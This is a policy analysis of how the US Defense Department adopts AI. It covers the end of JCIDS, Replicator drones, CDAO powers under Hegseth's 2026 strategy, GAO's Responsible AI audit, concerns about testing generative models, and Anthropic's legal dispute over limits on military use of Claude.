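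Allen said that users would want such tools "for the next twenty years" and asked how the Army and Navy were involved and who would pay. Alex Miller of the Army talked about connecting the two organizations' data but said little about paying for the tools. When Moore said her command's lessons would help others, Allen said that when he hears such claims, "my immediate assumption is it's a hoax." Miller assured him that the Army office responsible for air defense would use the lessons. Justin Fanelli, Miller's Navy counterpart, said that some requirements documents had shrunk from 300 pages to 10, which let more companies propose their own solutions. Each Navy AI pilot also needed someone from a program office ready to take it over if it worked. This addresses the problem that stalled Task Force 59, but most of these pilots were small and lasted about three months.

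Miller said color of money was still an obstacle. For example, if the military has never used a product in combat, he said, officials may insist that the Army pay for it with research money, even if the product is finished and works. He also complained that the services plan their budgets five years out and then pretend to be good at predicting what will happen.

Moore changed Allen's mind about the role of combatant commands in updating AI models. Three years earlier, he said, he would not have expected one to help. She explained that an enemy can put tires on an aircraft's wings to confuse a model that recognizes planes from above. If the developers need six months to retrain the model, the enemy can switch to something else. She wanted users to be able to label new images and start the retraining themselves, and was about to test five companies' products to see whether users could do this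 without an engineer's help.

### The end of JCIDS and the results of Replicator

On August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to end JCIDS within 120 days. The order let the services set requirements again after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The council of senior officers that oversaw JCIDS now ranks the services' most important shared problems. A new board selects some of them and recommends funding. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-lead the board, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025). The replacement process took effect on January 15, 2026, according to official slides, MHSRS's *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*.

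The board responds to a complaint similar to Allen's. In an opinion piece for Breaking Defense (2025), a co-author of the report *Required to Fail* wrote that JCIDS "divorced needs from resources," so approved requirements piled up without funding. The reform does less for Allen's request about combatant commands, because returning requirements to the services does not give the commands research money or staff with time to work with developers.

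Ending JCIDS also had a drawback. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, argues that JCIDS was slow but clarified what the military needed. Without minimum standards, companies may not know what to build, and the services may buy systems that cannot work together. Allen had credited JCIDS with much the same benefits.

Replicator is a useful test of Allen's argument because he had recommended it for a program of record. The Pentagon announced it in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

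Two officials who had worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The program was designed to use the services' existing funds instead of its own budget line, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said would avoid new bureaucracy. But the services then insisted on their existing contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the drones. Two separate offices handled the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its munition. (Congress did later provide some money for Replicator, about $200 million by Brown's account in March 2024.)

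Much of this supports Allen. The program tried to avoid the normal budget process and ended up depending on organizations with their own procedures and priorities. But Steckler also blames weak US manufacturing, and a program of record would not have fixed that.

### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler is a former Army aviation officer who now works at GovAI, a research organization. His study examines what slows military AI through the case of autonomous drones, drawing on his own service and on interviews. He identifies eight barriers, only some of which are mainly about rules. Like Allen, he does not measure how much delay each one causes.

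| Barrier | Example from Steckler | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models for small onboard computers do about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Technology |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept a drone program going after units stopped taking the drones to war | Habits and promotion incentives |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed one Replicator drone | Rules |
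| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Law and politics |
| Industrial challenges | US drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earths | Supply |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned Navy helicopter flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Rules and technology |
| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 put off an AI update, unsure about using it in combat | Operations |
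| Oversight | Pilots have waited anywhere from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Rules and operations |

Allen's paper and this list both cover bureaucracy, Congress and military units' use of new systems. Allen writes little about manufacturing and excludes testing from the paper's scope.

Allen and Steckler differ most on technology. Allen told the Senate that the military could act with the AI it had. Steckler argues that engineers must solve the technical problems of autonomous drones before the other barriers matter. A small drone can carry only a light computer and a limited battery, and its cameras have to cope with smoke, bad weather and decoys. Even in Ukraine, every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot.

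Much of this disagreement comes from the systems they chose. Allen's best examples are software that helps people sort through images, which can run on large computers while a person checks the results. Steckler's own account of Project Maven suggests that such software is already useful. An official told a reporter that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. Steckler cautions that faster targeting has not brought the United States strategic success in Iran. Allen's claim therefore holds up better for software that assists analysts than for small drones that must act alone.

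Allen mainly wants more contact between users and developers, while Steckler describes a case where the users already knew what was wrong. In 2014 the Army began pairing its Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which were slow to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army continued the program until 2025, partly because it rewarded officers for persistence and gave junior leaders no good way to report failure. Steckler wants anonymous reporting channels, which would help only if senior officers were willing to cancel programs. The case also suggests a risk in Allen's second request, since secure funding can keep a program going after it has stopped being useful.

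They largely agree about Congress. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, told Steckler that he left a meeting with House appropriators feeling as if he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes." The appropriators wanted a line-by-line account of his budget for a new organization that needed room to experiment.

Steckler also considers which barriers would remain in an all-out war with a rival such as China. He expects political resistance and bureaucracy to fade quickly, while parts shortages, the hardest technical problems and the need to retrain units would last much longer. If he is right, the rules Allen criticizes may be the easiest barriers to remove but not the most important ones for drones.

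A recent success suggests that the Pentagon can sometimes move quickly under existing rules. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to make an attack drone called LUCAS. The military was using it in combat less than a year later. The contract came through a Pentagon program that had existed since 2022. But SpektreWorks had reverse engineered the drone from Iran's Shahed, a design already proven in war, and it is unclear how many the company can make.

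## How much power the AI office should have, and which checks to remove

People outside the Pentagon's central AI office (CDAO) control most of the obstacles Allen describes, so the office needs either a boss who can influence those people or the authority to overrule them. The Defense Department moved the office down a level in August 2025, then five months later gave it more authority than it had ever had.

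### The move to the research office

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the CDAO to report to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, instead of to Feinberg himself. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of his memo, Feinberg wanted one official to oversee AI from strategy to fielding, and researchers to work more closely with the people who put AI into operation. He also wanted to settle who would maintain and fund the department's large AI platforms, and to simplify management.

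The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion." Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, approved of the 2022 merger but objected to this change. He said that, whatever the intent, taking away an organization's direct line to the secretary or deputy secretary sends a message that is "loud and clear: This isn't a priority."

Shanahan's worry has some precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence." Those officials had an interest in the matter, but Congress found their judgment persuasive enough that it later changed the law to require the unit's director to report straight to the secretary.

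Nine months after the move, Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said it had made AI "more prominent." In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), he said the CDAO could concentrate on delivering technology because it no longer had to run its own business office. Michael had also cut the department's list of critical technologies from 14 to six and kept AI on it. Mapes works under Michael, so his approval is weak evidence. The shorter list is a better answer to Shanahan because it shows the rest of the department that AI is still a priority.

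Allen's view of the move is unknown. He did not discuss it in the January 2026 CSIS podcast episode *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China*, though he spent about half of the episode on the department's new AI strategy. He did say that the under secretary for research was probably one of the five or six most powerful people in the department. He remembered the CIO, the JAIC's first boss, as less powerful than the secretary of the Army. By that account, the CDAO has lost rank since 2024 but has a stronger boss than the JAIC did when Allen joined it.

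Even the under secretary has limited influence over the services' money. In February 2026, GAO reported that the under secretary's office lacked the detailed, timely budget information it needed to tell whether the services' technology spending matched the department's priorities. GAO urged Congress to give the office authority to certify the services' research budgets, according to Defense One's *Pentagon leaders should have more control over services’ tech budgets, GAO suggests* (2026). The Army, Navy and Air Force disagreed.

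Higher rank had not given the CDAO control over the services either. Radha Plumb still reported directly to the deputy secretary in 2024, when she told Allen that her office left much to them.

### New powers over data and rules

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the CDAO's new powers on January 9, 2026, in a six-page AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued under its newer name. The most specific is the power to order any part of the department to release data to people with the right clearance and a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research, who either resolves the dispute or sends it to the deputy secretary.

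Hegseth also gave the services and agencies 30 days to hand over catalogs of their data. The department first required these catalogs in May 2021, which suggests that some organizations had not kept them up to date.

Allen was delighted with the data rule. He said he and his colleagues at the JAIC had to "beg, plead" for data. Some organizations refused, and others agreed but never delivered. The JAIC then had to go "crawling" to the CIO for help. Allen thought an organization that refused under the new rule would be starting a fight it would probably lose.

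Allen did not say whether the JAIC still had to beg for data after January 2021, when it began reporting to the deputy secretary. If organizations kept refusing, the new reporting line was not enough to get the center its data.

Hegseth also told the under secretary to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. It can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute and refer other obstacles to more senior officials. Before that, the CDAO could only ask for waivers. The board cannot change color-of-money limits, which Congress sets, or the federal law that makes the officials who issue ATOs accountable for security breaches.

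Another order set the CDAO a target of having the newest commercial AI models running on the department's networks within 30 days of their public release. The CDAO must treat this as a main criterion when it buys models. An ordinary ATO takes far longer than 30 days. A new version of a model might not need a full ATO if it runs on a platform that already has one, but 30 days would still be very fast for a classified network.

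The strategy also includes seven flagship projects:

| Area | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Try out new ways to fight with and against AI |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | Use AI agents for planning and managing battles |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Improve AI simulations of war |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
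| Intelligence | Project Grant | Make deterrence more dynamic and its results easier to interpret |
| Office work | GenAI.mil | Give all three million personnel access to leading AI models |
| Office work | Enterprise Agents | Develop a standard way to build and deploy office agents |

Each project has a single accountable leader and had six months to show its first users a working version. The project descriptions are so brief that Allen, who used to run AI strategy for the JAIC, said he had "no idea" what Project Grant was about. He also pointed out that the projects had no stated budget.

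The services, commands and agencies each had to choose at least three similar projects of their own, which the CDAO would rank by speed and impact. Hegseth also threatened the funding of military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI. The department's cost assessment director would review them for "resourcing adjustment," which Allen took to mean a budget cut.

### Allen's comparison with earlier strategies

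Allen called the strategy bolder and more forceful than its predecessors. Returning to his image of a kinked hose, he said previous administrations had mostly turned up the water pressure by adding money and staff, while Hegseth was trying to straighten the hose.

Before Hegseth, Kathleen Hicks had also told the CDAO to "break down barriers to data and AI adoption" in February 2022, and the department issued its guidance on continuous ATOs that same year. But Hicks wanted the CDAO to work within the department's existing processes, which in practice meant persuading the offices responsible for the barriers. Hegseth gave the CDAO and its boss ways to overrule those offices.

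Allen was also judging a strategy close to his own work. Before leaving the government, he had drafted a paper on what an updated AI strategy should contain, and he described the new one as a direct successor to projects he had worked on and sometimes led. His experience helped him explain the bureaucratic language but also gave him reason to welcome a strategy that took up his complaints.

### Whether the powers make up for the lower rank

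The AI office's powers are probably enough to get it data. An organization that could once ignore the JAIC must now explain itself within a week, and the deputy secretary still has the last word. The weak point is that Michael has five other critical technologies to promote and may not want to quarrel with the Army over every data set. The powers also rest on a memo, which a later secretary could cancel.

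The CDAO has much less power over money than over data. It can make the Army share its maintenance records, for example, but it cannot make the Army pay for a tool that uses them. The lack of a buyer held back Task Force 59's drones.

The early results are mixed. GenAI.mil has spread quickly, but the department missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its flagship projects and said nothing about their status, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), an article on the national security site War on the Rocks. In May, Federal News Network reported that the CDAO had recently asked companies for Swarm Forge proposals, which left about two months to choose a company and show a result.

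Hegseth had also called for parts of the department to accept each other's ATOs quickly, but by July that was still not certain.

Access to data has not solved the problem of managing it, either. Federal News Network described Advana, the data platform the CDAO took over in 2022, as a "victim of its own success." It had gained so many users and tools that the department split it into three programs. Mapes said none of the department's AI would succeed unless the department got its "own data house in order." He did not say how often the CDAO had used its power to demand data from others.

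A higher rank might not have prevented any of this. The missed deadline could have come from poor planning, slow contracting or technology that was not ready. For now, the new powers look useful, but there is little public evidence of what they have achieved.

### Taking risks as if at war

Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war." He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment, which usually means that an AI system does what people intend.

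Allen supported the wartime approach and again pointed to Ukraine. He said Ukrainians had adopted AI quickly because war had changed their attitude to risk, and he expected the same attitude to speed up the Pentagon. He called the ATO process "truly awful" and joked that it involved a 10,000-year review of a program's code.

The comparison with Ukraine has limits. An army fighting an invasion may lose more by waiting for a tool than by using a faulty one. That is less clear for an American payroll system, or for a weapon the military may not need for years. Even in wartime, the right amount of risk depends on what the software does and what happens if it fails.

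Allen seems to accept this in practice. He said that ATOs exist to deal with "very real" cybersecurity concerns, and that the department has to address those concerns in some other way if it changes the process. He expected security certification to make the 30-day target very hard to meet, and hoped the pressure would lead the department to invest in AI that can check software automatically.

Allen was more cautious about weapons. In January 2026, he said AI agents were already useful to programmers but not reliable enough for most tasks involving the use of force. He thought the department should experiment with them anyway, and expected it would be difficult to make them reliable.

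He also warned about training AI in simulations. In a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, an AI pilot beat human fighter pilots in a simulator, partly because it could shoot distant aircraft head-on with near-perfect aim. If real bullets scatter more than simulated ones, tactics that rely on that accuracy could be disastrous. A simulation can also leave out something important. Allen's example was that an AI will never invent trench warfare if its simulated soldiers cannot dig.

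Allen thus wants the department to keep the purpose of its checks and replace slow procedures with faster ones. This is sensible, but it depends on having the people and tools to run the new procedures.

### What GAO found about oversight

GAO examined some of that capacity in an audit of Responsible AI dated October 14, 2026. Responsible AI is the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department also expects the approach to speed up adoption, because it thinks troops will use AI sooner if they trust it. The CDAO writes the guidance, while the services and agencies do most of the work.

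As of February 2026, the CDAO had filled only three of the 10 posts authorized for this work (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). The posts included an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring after its move to the under secretary, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit by the news site Bot Mutiny. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained unfinished.

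The department's main working group on the subject also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the group could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for example, was setting up its own oversight and had trouble learning what others were doing. The group has resumed meeting, but GAO warned that it could lapse again because it has no charter.

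Hegseth's strategy did not cause all of this, since the meetings stopped more than a year before he issued it, when the CDAO still reported to the deputy secretary. The vacancies are a stronger argument against the 2025 move because officials linked them to the reorganization.

The audit measures whether the department has people and procedures to catch problems, and does not show that any particular system was unsafe. GAO also surveyed 10 services, agencies and commands about one AI project each, and nine had at least taken steps to set up oversight bodies. The sample is too small to represent the 378 AI uses the department reported in February, but it suggests that oversight depends on more than the central office's staffing. Some oversight gaps were practical. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said companies would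 not reveal enough about how their models worked.

The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the working group a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. The shortage illustrates Allen's complaint about technical talent. If the CDAO cannot hire people to assess AI, it will struggle to replace slow checks with quick ones.

### Kane and Chaudhry on testing

Kane and Chaudhry agree with Allen that the department should have removed many of its barriers long ago, but they worry about whether it can now evaluate AI systems before using them. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets. In May, the department increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry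 say it did not expand its evaluation staff or facilities to match.

Generative models are harder to test than the earlier systems Project Maven used to find objects in images. They do many jobs, and developers update them often, so one test before deployment is not enough. They can also present wrong answers persuasively. A target list with exact coordinates may look reliable to a tired officer even if the model made a mistake.

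To show how unreliable models can be, Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the models that a 30-day rule would bring in now. It also tests general knowledge, which is quite different from choosing targets with military data. Whatever the benchmark shows, each new model would need to be tested on the department's own tasks to know its error rate there.

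Kane and Chaudhry add that rushing these tests could eventually slow adoption. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, troops may lose trust in it after a few bad experiences and stop using it. A presidential memo of June 2026 repeated the demand for new models within a month. It also called for AI to be reliable and controllable, but did not assign that job to any particular office or direct money to it.

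Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside ATOs and contracting. Allen left testing out of his 2023 paper, so his evidence about data and network approval does not show that testing is equally wasteful. The department can often drop a duplicate security review without losing information, but if it doesn't test whether a model confuses ambulances with military trucks, it may not find out until the model is used in combat.

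### Anthropic's limits on military use

Hegseth's strategy also required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use," which led to a dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to give up its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in March 2026 Hegseth declared its technology a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Allen's podcast covered the dispute in February, in CSIS's *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon*, and again in March. The February episode was billed as presenting the best arguments for each side, but Allen's own position is not established. In August, a federal judge in California blocked the government's wider campaign against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*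 (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.
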